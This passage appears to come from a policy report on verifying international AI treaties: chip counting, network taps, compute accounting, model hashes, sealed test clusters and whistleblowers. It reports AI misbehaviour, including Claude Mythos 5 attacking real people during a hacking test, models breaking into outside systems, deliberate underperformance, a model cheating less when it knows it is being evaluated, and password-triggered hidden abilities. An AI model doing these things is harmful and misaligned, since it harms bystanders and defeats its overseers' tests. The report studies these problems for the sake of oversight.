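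Sampling works better on chips than on buildings. If a country has registered a million chips and secretly removed 10,000 of them (1 per cent), inspectors who ask to see 300 registered chips chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. If the country has removed only 1,000, they must check about 3,000 to have the same chance. Even that is a modest effort for a permanent inspectorate, and it would detect the removal without inspectors having to find where the chips went.

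None of this applies to undeclared sites, which are not on the list from which inspectors choose.

### What known chips are computing

A full count shows that the chips are where they should be, but inspectors also need to know whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. The proposed methods for finding out differ mainly in where the evidence comes from.

The most direct evidence would come from the chip. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could issue a signed record of every job, including its code and data. Many chips already have some version of this. Baker and colleagues think chip security features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they doubt that current versions would withstand a determined state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities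 discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind. Some flaws can't be fixed once a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion, based on Baker and colleagues' figures. Each government would also have to trust chips that the other might have designed or made.

Network taps avoid that problem because they are separate devices that record the traffic between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a tap that records everything entering and leaving a cluster without giving inspectors the contents. A passive splitter copies the light in the optical fibres. The device then calculates a hash of each piece of traffic, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the data and can't be turned back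 into it. Inspectors keep the hashes and the times. They can later demand that the operator produce the original data and show that its declared jobs account for all of it. The Oxford page on the paper expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is cheap but implies that the full design had not yet been built.

Inspectors would not have to check every record, because detecting one forbidden job would be enough to expose a state's secret cheating. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, proposes capturing everything and re-running a random sample. If one job in 10,000 is forbidden, re-running 30,000 jobs has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

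Screening so many jobs would also produce false alarms. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of jobs a day. If a hardware fault or a software quirk made one legitimate job in a million fail the check, inspectors would get several false alarms daily, and a cheat could blame a real violation on the same faults. Engineers would have to learn what innocent errors look like before governments relied on the system. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could learn little from encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the key, and that the most thorough taps would require new hardware beside the chips.

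A simpler method is to limit how much the machines can communicate. Many machines training a model together must keep exchanging large updates, whereas copies of a model answering users' questions work almost independently. A cap on traffic between machines could therefore let a data centre serve customers while making large training runs impractical.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two linked machines with two chips each in July. Training produced about 1 gigabyte a second, roughly 100,000 times the 10 kilobytes or so a second from answering text queries. Generating images came closest to their proposed cap of 1 megabyte a second, with bursts of about 700 kilobytes. A training method designed to communicate rarely cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take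 about 28 hours to send at the cap.

This is encouraging, but the prototype used only four chips, far fewer than 100,000. It also relied on monitoring software running on the operator's own machines, which a dishonest operator could tamper with. Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard better low-communication training as the main threat to the method, and several research groups are working on such training for legitimate reasons. Physical network taps are at a similar stage. Two engineering firms, Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026, have built prototypes, but nobody has published a trial in a full-size data centre whose owner was trying to cheat.

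### Accounting for every operation

Inspectors could make a rougher check with power sensors, without reading any data. The sensors measure how hard the chips are working, and inspectors compare the result with the declared jobs. A mismatch is a sign of hidden work, and so is a job that takes longer than it should. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add such sensors to existing data centres, but analysing the measurements still involves unsolved problems.

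Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Inspectors estimate that the chips ran at 40 per cent of that peak for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds:

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The operator has declared jobs totalling 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That leaves about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 23 per cent, unexplained, which is more than twice the largest training run that MIRI's draft would permit.

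The conclusion is only as good as the figure of 40 per cent, which engineers call utilisation. Chips often wait for data, and some break down. Inspectors can't read utilisation directly from a power meter, and a small error makes a big difference:

| Actual utilisation | Total computing in 30 days | Unexplained | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | almost nothing | under 1% |
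| 35% | 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 12% |
| 40% | 10.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 23% |
| 45% | 11.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 31% |

An operator accused of hiding a quarter of its computing could reply that its software was inefficient, running at only 31 per cent efficiency. Inspectors could test this by re-running some of the declared jobs on their own machines and measuring their efficiency. They would also need to know which number format the jobs used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and the peak with 16-bit numbers is about half that. An inspector who assumed the wrong format could be wrong by a factor of two.

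The same arithmetic shows how accurate the measurements must be. Each percentage point of utilisation at this site equals about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP a month, so a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP over one month would use just under four points. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would use only 0.4 of a point, which would be extremely hard to tell from ordinary variation. Material accounting at large nuclear plants has the same problem.

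Compute accounting is therefore best at finding large violations at moderately sized sites. Cankaya goes further and argues that compute totals can't stop covert AI development, because they reveal too little about what each job did. Inspectors could still use the totals to decide which sites to examine more closely.

### As training gets cheaper

All these checks become weaker as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Suppose that such a model needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today. MIRI assumes in its draft that this number falls by two-thirds each year. The model would then need 10,000 after about two years, which is roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, and 1,000 after about four. IFP estimates a tenfold improvement each year, which would cut the need to 10,000 after one year and 1,000 after two. New chips also do more work per watt, so the building that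 houses them would shrink further.

Smaller training runs would also be harder to find at declared sites. If the secret run in the accounting example needed 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁴, it would take up only 0.4% of the 10,000-chip site's capacity, and inspectors probably couldn't find it even with better power meters. Network taps and records of individual jobs would work better, since inspectors can use them to identify a forbidden job without first noticing a gap in the totals, but inspectors would have to use them at more sites.

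Chip tracking should remain useful longest. Inspectors can follow a single chip as easily as one in a group of a thousand, and *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that secret factories for frontier chips will remain infeasible for some years. Inspectors would still have to find chips made before tracking began, and that stock grows every year tracking is delayed. Governments therefore have a good reason to start registering chips before they agree on rules for their use.

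Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments understand new dangers and can prepare defences before many others can build the same systems. They do not expect it to keep a given capability out of reach forever. Governments that needed more time could restrict chip production or large experiments, at considerable cost. The notice rule fits this aim well as long as officials revise its threshold, but lowering the threshold indefinitely would bring thousands of ordinary data centres under inspection.

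Some violations use too little computing for any of these methods to detect. A researcher can test a new training technique on a few dozen chips, and if it works, it may make every later training run cheaper. A developer may also use a finished model to do forbidden research, which inspectors could not tell from ordinary use with the power meter and the traffic cap. Breaches of the security rule leave no pattern in computing use. To find these, inspectors would have to examine documents and the content of computing jobs, or rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

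### Tests that could settle the argument

Nobody has measured how often the methods for finding a hidden violation would succeed against a capable government. The optimists and the sceptics disagree about this, though they mostly agree about which methods exist.

The most useful experiment would be a search for real hidden clusters. Two or three friendly governments could each hide clusters of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 chips on their own territory and ask the others to find them using satellites, trade records and electricity data. If the searchers found most of the 1,000-chip clusters without many false alarms, the sceptics' lower limit for detection would be too high. If they missed several of the 10,000-chip clusters, even the notice rule would be hard to enforce. IFP's proposed cheating competition would test how well taps and meters work at declared sites, but not whether inspectors could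 find hidden ones, because the teams would know where each other's clusters were.

Governments could also try to locate every advanced AI chip made in a single year, using the manufacturers' own records. If they found all but a fraction of 1 per cent, Harack and colleagues' hopes would look much more realistic. If a tenth were still missing after a year of cooperation, inspectors could hardly expect to do better in a country that was hiding its chips.

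A third uncertainty is how well low-communication training works for the largest models. A public trial with thousands of chips behind slow connections would show whether traffic caps are viable. It would also show whether inspectors need to worry about many small sites working together, as Harack and colleagues assume they do. Such coordination would make satellite searches far less useful. The leading developers may already know the answer, but they have commercial reasons not to share it.

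## Whether inspectors could check safety claims without taking secrets

A country with no hidden data centres can still release a dangerous model from a declared one. To rule that out, inspectors have to examine the model, which is the most valuable thing its developer owns. Baker and colleagues give an example of a rule that inspectors might check. Developers would test each new frontier model for how much it widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it, and confirm the reduction with further tests, before deploying the model widely.

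Suppose a developer in State B finishes a model with a trillion parameters under such a rule. It declares the model and its test results to the national authority, which passes them to the inspection body. The inspectors want to know whether the results are genuine and whether the model that was tested is the one customers will get. The developer doesn't want the inspectors to obtain the weights, the training methods or anything else that would help a rival.

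### Matching the tested model to the one in use

The declaration includes a cryptographic hash of the weights, the same kind of fingerprint that network taps would take of a cluster's traffic. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character fingerprint for a file of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the developer can't swap the file later without the inspectors noticing. The inspectors can keep the fingerprint for years without holding any part of the model. At two gigabytes a second, a computer would hash this model's two terabytes in about 17 minutes.

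A matching hash shows only that two files are identical. The developer could still show inspectors the declared weights and use different ones to answer customers. To check, inspectors could run a random sample of real requests through the declared weights and compare the answers with those customers received. If the developer used another model for one request in 20, a sample of 59 requests would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that the other model answered.

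The answers will not always match, even if the developer is honest. Chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how busy the server is. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Over billions of operations, such differences can change a word in the answer, and the words after it may then differ too. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation, which inspectors would need before they could treat a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

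Hash checks are also stricter than a treaty would need. Developers often update their models and make compressed versions that cost less to run, and each version has a new hash even if it behaves almost identically to the original. The treaty would have to specify which changes require new tests. It would also have to cover the instructions, tools and filters that surround a model, which affect what it does for customers but are not in the weights.

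### Re-running part of the training

A developer could train its model to fail questions about viruses unless the user types a password. The tested and deployed files would be the same, so their hashes would match, and the tests would miss the hidden ability. Inspectors therefore have some reason to ask how the developer made the model.

One proposed check uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the training software's other settings that developers save during training. The developer gives inspectors hashes of every checkpoint, the code and the data. Inspectors later pick a few stretches of the run at random. For each stretch, they load the starting checkpoint, repeat the declared training and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint, allowing for rounding.

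If the developer saved a checkpoint every hour, the 100-day run on 10,000 chips in the opening section would contain 2,400 stretches. Inspectors could re-run 24 of them in about ten days on 1,000 similar chips. If the developer had departed from its declared method in a tenth of the stretches, inspectors would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it had done so in only one stretch, the chance would be 1 per cent. A round of training that hides an ability might fit within a single stretch, so inspectors would do better to repeat all of the final rounds and sample only from the long early stage.

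This check has a serious gap, because a developer might design its declared code or data to deceive inspectors. If the developer scattered the password lesson among billions of declared documents, every stretch would still reproduce perfectly. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests to detect such tricks.

### A cluster that releases only the result

Inspectors can't run these checks on their own computers without taking a copy of the model, and if they use the developer's computers, they have to trust those machines. Baker and colleagues therefore propose small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure. Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a mutually verified data centre for computations that keep each party's data private.

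The developer and the inspectors would examine the hardware, seal the room and guard it together. The developer would bring the model's weights on encrypted drives, and the inspectors would bring their tests. Software that both had reviewed would run the tests and release only the outputs agreed in advance. Afterwards, both would watch a technician wipe or destroy the drives.

How much an inspection could leak depends on what information inspectors take out of the room. Pass-or-fail results on 20 tests contain at most 20 bits of information, while the weights in this example contain 16 trillion bits, so nobody could steal the model through the results. But a training method takes far less information to describe, and one careless sentence in a written report could reveal a useful one. As with managed access at a chemical plant, the developer would want to review any free text before it left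 the room.

Inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret. Detailed questions about making a pathogen are dangerous to circulate, and a developer that knew them could train its model to answer them wrongly. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices. The developer would then have to run a test it had not seen on its model weights, its most valuable file. The parties could reduce the risk to the weights by allowing only text questions and marking the answers with a grading program that both had reviewed.

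| Check | What it could show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Two files are identical | Technology in everyday use |
| Replay of customer requests | The declared model is answering customers | Possible in principle, but needs control of rounding differences |
| Repeat of safety tests by outsiders | The developer's results hold up | Government institutes do this, mostly with the developer's consent |
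| Partial re-running of training | The declared method produced the weights | Proposal, with no dependable defence against deceptive data |
| Jointly secured cluster | Test results, without anyone copying the model | Proposal |

### Repeating the developer's tests

Repeating the tests is the most familiar part of the inspection, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already does this when developers agree. But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2. An inspection body would need a right of access that developers could not withdraw for particular models.

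An inspection body would need the same depth of access to every developer's models. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for AISI, they could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. With such uneven access, developers in two countries could both pass an inspection after very different levels of scrutiny.

The tests themselves can cause harm. In July, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust, against real people unconnected to the test. AISI had given the model internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, then resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure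 environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A sealed cluster with no internet access would have prevented the attack but made the test less realistic.

### Comparing the records

State B's inspectors now have a set of scores. They compare these with the developer's records to see whether the company left out other tests it ran, or tested an earlier version that did worse. They also ask the engineers which version they shipped and whether anyone told them to repeat a test until the model passed.

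Even an honest company may not know everything in its own records. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. Inspectors should therefore ask for whole categories of records rather than rely on a company's list of relevant ones. They could search the records inside the secured cluster so that customers' data and research notes wouldn't leave it.

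The resulting finding would be narrow. It might read: "The weights with this hash scored below the agreed limit on all 14 required tests. Sampled answers to customers in March came from the same weights. The developer has not yet supplied two of the requested test logs." Another government could use this finding, but it wouldn't show that the model is safe.

### What a pass is worth

A test can miss a danger because nobody thought to check for it, or because users later give the model better tools. The model may also perform below its ability in the test. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarised AISI research which found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to. As of January, AISI had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. This is only slightly reassuring for a treaty, because a government that wanted to cheat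 could prompt its model to underperform.

On 2 December AISI published a finding that makes a good test result harder to interpret. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's published method for testing models' behaviour, rather than their knowledge, uses simulated jobs. In the version that Souly and colleagues describe, the model works as a research assistant in an imaginary frontier AI laboratory. The testers study whether it sabotages safety research and whether it can tell the simulation from real use. The test reported in December may have used other scenarios.

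Suppose State B's inspectors run 500 such scenarios and see no sabotage. If the model never suspected a test, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that it sabotages work less than 0.6 per cent of the time. But if it considered the possibility in 96 per cent of runs, only 20 runs show how it behaves when it did not. At the same confidence level, 20 runs without sabotage rule out only a sabotage rate above about 14 per cent. The inspectors could report that the model behaved well when it thought it might be in a test, but they could say very little about how it behaves otherwise.

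The 96 per cent figure does not show that the suspicion changed what the model did, and the evidence on that is mixed. A small experiment in the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a large effect. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, released alongside Mythos 5.2, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt included a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The previous version's rate hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

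OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared six models' behavior in safety tests with their behavior in similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. This helps reconcile the two studies, since peralice's extra line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. Inspectors might therefore learn more by disguising what they are measuring than by trying to make a test look like ordinary work.

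Developers' own figures aren't enough to check their safety claims. Anthropic's automated audits found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for barely estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An inspection body could require that estimate, because developers can run the same scenario with and without clues that it is a test.

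Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Inspectors should do the same, and trust a failed test more readily than a passed one.

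Inspectors can supplement tests with evidence from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. Monitoring may become less reliable because it often depends on reading a model's written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Inspectors could instead study the model's internal calculations, but that requires the deepest access. Better tests therefore make an inspection more dependent on having a secured cluster to run them in.

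### Models that stay inside the company

State B's developer could avoid inspection by never releasing the model, and some of the most capable models are already used only inside the companies that built them. In August Anthropic described one called "Model 2", which its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

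This gap may grow if companies keep more of their models internal. Mills (2026), in the 24 November Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If inspections were tied to release, doing so would put the models that worry employees most beyond inspectors' reach. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills also reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

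The obvious fix is to require the tests before substantial internal use. Negotiators would have to define "substantial" in a way that inspectors could check. They might set a threshold for the number of staff with access or for the amount of computing used to run the model, or they might apply the rule as soon as a model can change the company's code without a person's approval. Login records and compute accounting would give inspectors evidence on the first two, and embedded evaluators might notice the third.

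Some of the necessary work already exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before internal use. AISI has tested early versions of Anthropic models for sabotage of safety research in simulations of work inside an AI company. But both are voluntary, and inspectors can't ask for an internal model's review unless the developer tells them the model exists. Companies also make many experimental versions that they soon discard, so if each one needed a full inspection, inspectors would spend most of their time on models nobody would use.

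### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Baker and colleagues' sample rule covers both required tests and the risk that remains. Inspectors can establish whether a developer ran those tests, but whether the remaining risk is "unmanageable" depends on how much danger a government will tolerate and what it expects to gain.

| Question | Evidence | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer run the required tests on this model? | Hashes, test logs, repeated tests | Inspectors |
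| Do two people have to approve any copying of the weights? | Access records, an attempted copy under supervision | Inspectors |
| Would the security stop a foreign intelligence service? | Simulated attacks, expert opinion | Security specialists, with room for disagreement |
| Do the tests measure the danger well enough? | Research on how results compare with real use | A technical panel |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | All of the above, plus the expected benefits | Governments |

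Negotiators can move a question up this table by making the rule more specific, as the security rule shows. If the rule is "Protect the weights adequately", inspectors have to judge what is adequate at every visit. If it is "Keep the weights on machines that allow no more than a set rate of outgoing data", they don't, because experts made that judgement when they wrote the standard. But a company could follow the standard exactly and its weights could still be easy to steal by a method the drafters never considered.

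Developers now mostly answer the last question themselves. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. The same month, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The report's central claims are that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely". An inspector could check the experiments behind these claims, but no measurement can show that a "very unlikely" risk is acceptable.

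The national authority is the natural first judge of whether a model can be released, since it has the legal power to stop a company and answers to the people who would bear much of the risk. But it may favour a company from its own country, and a dangerous model can harm people in countries that had no say in the decision. A treaty could require the authority to publish its reasons to the other parties and let any of them ask the governing board for a review within a fixed period. If governments accepted the same test scores but disagreed about the risk, another test by a third institute would not help. The treaty would have to specify whether the model stays off the market while the board decides, and how many votes are needed to release it.

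## What insiders could reveal to inspectors

A government may hide a data centre from satellites, but it still needs people to wire the building, install the chips and write the training code. Some of them will understand what they are working on and could tell an inspector. Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking an agreement, including whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective means of finding covert projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could have whistleblower programmes and interviews working within a year.

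Insiders also make the instruments harder to cheat. A state that wants to defeat the security features of its own chips needs specialists to find flaws and technicians to tamper with the hardware, and any of them could become a witness. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Inspectors could hope to identify most of the leading researchers and give them a chance to talk.

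### Reporting as a citizen's duty

The physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1946 that citizens help monitor nuclear agreements, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime bomb project and spent decades campaigning for disarmament, revived the idea in 1992 and called it "societal verification".

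In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) discussed a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. He argued that instruments that catch 90 to 95 per cent of violations are good enough for most weapons, but that a state that kept even a few nuclear bombs could blackmail everyone else. He therefore proposed that the treaty require every member to pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. Telling foreigners about a secret weapons programme would then be a legal obligation instead of treason. Lewis Bohn, an earlier advocate, wanted to go further and make it a crime to keep a violation secret.

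Rotblat also wanted scientists to watch their own profession. They could keep a register of experts and notice when one changed jobs or stopped publishing. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, officials would similarly monitor where researchers with relevant skills are working.

Rotblat's evidence that people would report on their own government was a 1958 opinion poll in six countries. In every country, at least half of respondents said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Scientists and engineers were the most willing, at 84 per cent, against 69 per cent of everyone else. But respondents risked nothing by saying yes, and all six countries were democracies. Rotblat replied that a dictatorship joining the treaty would have to admit monitoring offices, and that inspectors would need only a few genuine reports.

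A legal duty to report violations would probably have a limited effect, because a government that is secretly breaking a treaty will not prosecute its own staff for keeping quiet. The duty could still reassure someone who already wanted to speak. It works better when the head of the organization wants the information. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter, and their replies filled almost 700 pages. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that leaders make similar public statements about secret AI projects.

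No nuclear treaty contains Rotblat's rule. A "Rotblat clause" was proposed during the negotiations on the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but governments did not agree to it. No nuclear-armed state took part in those talks, so even countries without nuclear weapons were unwilling to accept the idea.

### Four secrets that insiders or exiles exposed

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so Western intelligence agencies had to detect the Soviet germ weapons programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that nearly 50 institutes and factories had worked on biological weapons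 under civilian cover, many of them in a supposed pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. British and American specialists visited some of the sites in January 1991. Even so, insiders could reveal only part of the programme. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Biopreparat's own managers lacked the clearances to learn about decisions at the highest level.

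Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it let American inspectors visit its nuclear complex at Dimona in the 1960s. They found no evidence of weapons work in 1964 or 1965, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception*. Haaretz recounts that the team that visited on 30 January 1965 reported no "weapons-related activities". The inspectors missed a six-storey underground plant for separating plutonium, which Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* calls the project's deeper secret. Mordechai Vanunu later worked there as a technician for nearly ten years. In October 1986 The Sunday Times' *Revealed* published his account and concluded that the factory had been making warheads for 20 years. Francis Perrin, the former head of France's atomic energy commission, confirmed that Dimona had been a weapons complex from the start, according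 to the Jewish Virtual Library. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu before the story appeared, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

By July 1995, UN inspectors in Iraq had used import records to press the government into admitting that it had produced germ agents, though it still denied putting them into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Without waiting to find out what he would say, Iraq admitted filling 25 missile warheads and about 160 bombs with germ agents, disclosed its crash plan for a nuclear bomb, and led inspectors to crates of documents on a chicken farm. Fear of Kamel's testimony helped the inspectors at least as much as the testimony itself. Kamel went home in February 1996 after Saddam promised to pardon him, and was killed within days.

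The Iranian case is the least certain example of an insider's report. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told a press conference in Washington about a secret nuclear site near Natanz. IAEA inspectors had never been there. Iran had not yet brought nuclear material to the plant, and the rules it then followed did not require it to declare a plant until 180 days before doing so. The exiles thought the site would make reactor fuel. Independent analysts identified it from satellite images as an enrichment plant, and inspectors who visited in February 2003 found centrifuges already installed. American intelligence was apparently already watching the site, and some people suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave the exiles their information.

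These four cases are all successes, and nobody can list the secrets that insiders kept. Three of the four disclosures also came very late. Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years, the factory at Dimona for about 20, and Iraq had filled its germ weapons nearly five years before Kamel fled. Only Natanz was revealed before the plant had started operating. A large training run may be over in a few months, so an AI inspectorate can't wait for somebody to defect.

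### Routine meetings between staff and inspectors

Encryption software protects a message while it travels, but it does not help an engineer whose laptop contains spyware or who has a camera behind the desk. Baker and colleagues would therefore have inspectors meet staff regularly, whether or not anyone had something to report. The inspectors would secure a building near the developer's offices, and the agreement would oblige the developer to send relevant employees there at set intervals. Because all of them would go, a visit wouldn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. Every visit would also last the same time, so the employer couldn't tell who had a lot to say.

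The meetings need not take much time. If a developer has 300 people working on frontier models and each spends 20 minutes with the inspectors every quarter, the total is 400 hours of staff time a year. Suppliers are harder to cover. TSMC alone has around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to concentrate on those most likely to know something. A dishonest developer might leave people off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, ask interviewees about their supposed jobs, and check whether the number of people seems normal for the work. Anyone in a falsified group could also report the deception.

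Many employees will have no idea that their employer is breaking the rules, but they may know a fact that contradicts its declaration. An engineer who spent five months on a training run would notice if the declaration said six weeks. Baker and colleagues suggest a simple way to let staff check this without showing the inspectors any secrets:

1. The developer loads the relevant declarations onto a single computer in the secured building.
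2. The inspectors take a hash of the files to compare with what the developer has declared elsewhere.
3. The employee reads the parts that concern their own work. A representative of each side stays in the room, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
4. The employee tells the inspectors whether anything is wrong.

The two sides would also agree on what employees may disclose. Employees could describe a suspected violation in general terms and give enough detail to investigate it, but they could not hand over models, data or code. Inspectors could ask only agreed kinds of question, and employees could tell the developer if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets. This would give the developer some protection against spying, though an inspector might still learn something from what an engineer says in conversation.

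Different violations would have different witnesses, as this summary of Baker and colleagues' analysis shows:

| Violation | People who might know |
|---|---|
| A false declaration about a known project | Its researchers and engineers, the officials who ordered the deception, and anyone who helped to fool the instruments |
| A secret job at a known data centre | The engineers running it, staff on the project used as cover, and the data centre's managers |
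| A hidden data centre | Builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and power, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments |

The best witnesses for the testing rule would be the few people who ran the tests and know whether they discarded a bad result. Far more people would see breaches of the security rule, because those breaches show in everyday work.

### Interviewing people who do not volunteer

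Inspectors can also learn from employees who don't intend to report anything. In an interview, an employee may reveal a violation by accident or contradict a colleague. If a developer has declared one long run as two unrelated short ones, inspectors could ask five engineers separately why the first run stopped, who decided to start the second, and what they did in the week between. The engineers could agree on a story in advance, but it would have to cover a great many details.

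There is good precedent for interviews, since the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview plant staff, and IAEA inspectors may question operators when looking for undeclared material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends holding the interviews on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety. Scher and colleagues would let the researcher's home state oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. That would protect a researcher from bullying by foreign officials, but few people would admit to a violation while an official of their own government was listening.

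Employees also have ordinary reasons to hold back. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that staff might censor themselves even with a reviewer their own company invited, because they may profit if the company releases the model or rises in market value, and may worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. The paper recommends that reviewers interview staff privately, in a way staff can believe is anonymous, and that managers clearly explain what staff are free to say.

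Lie detectors would add little. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. If 10 of 1,000 employees are lying, a test that catches 80 per cent of liars and wrongly flags 16 per cent of honest people would flag 8 liars and about 158 honest people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* supports research on better methods, since even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such research because a government with a reliable lie detector could use it against its own citizens. The government could also use it to identify whistleblowers.

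### What thirty whistleblowers had in common

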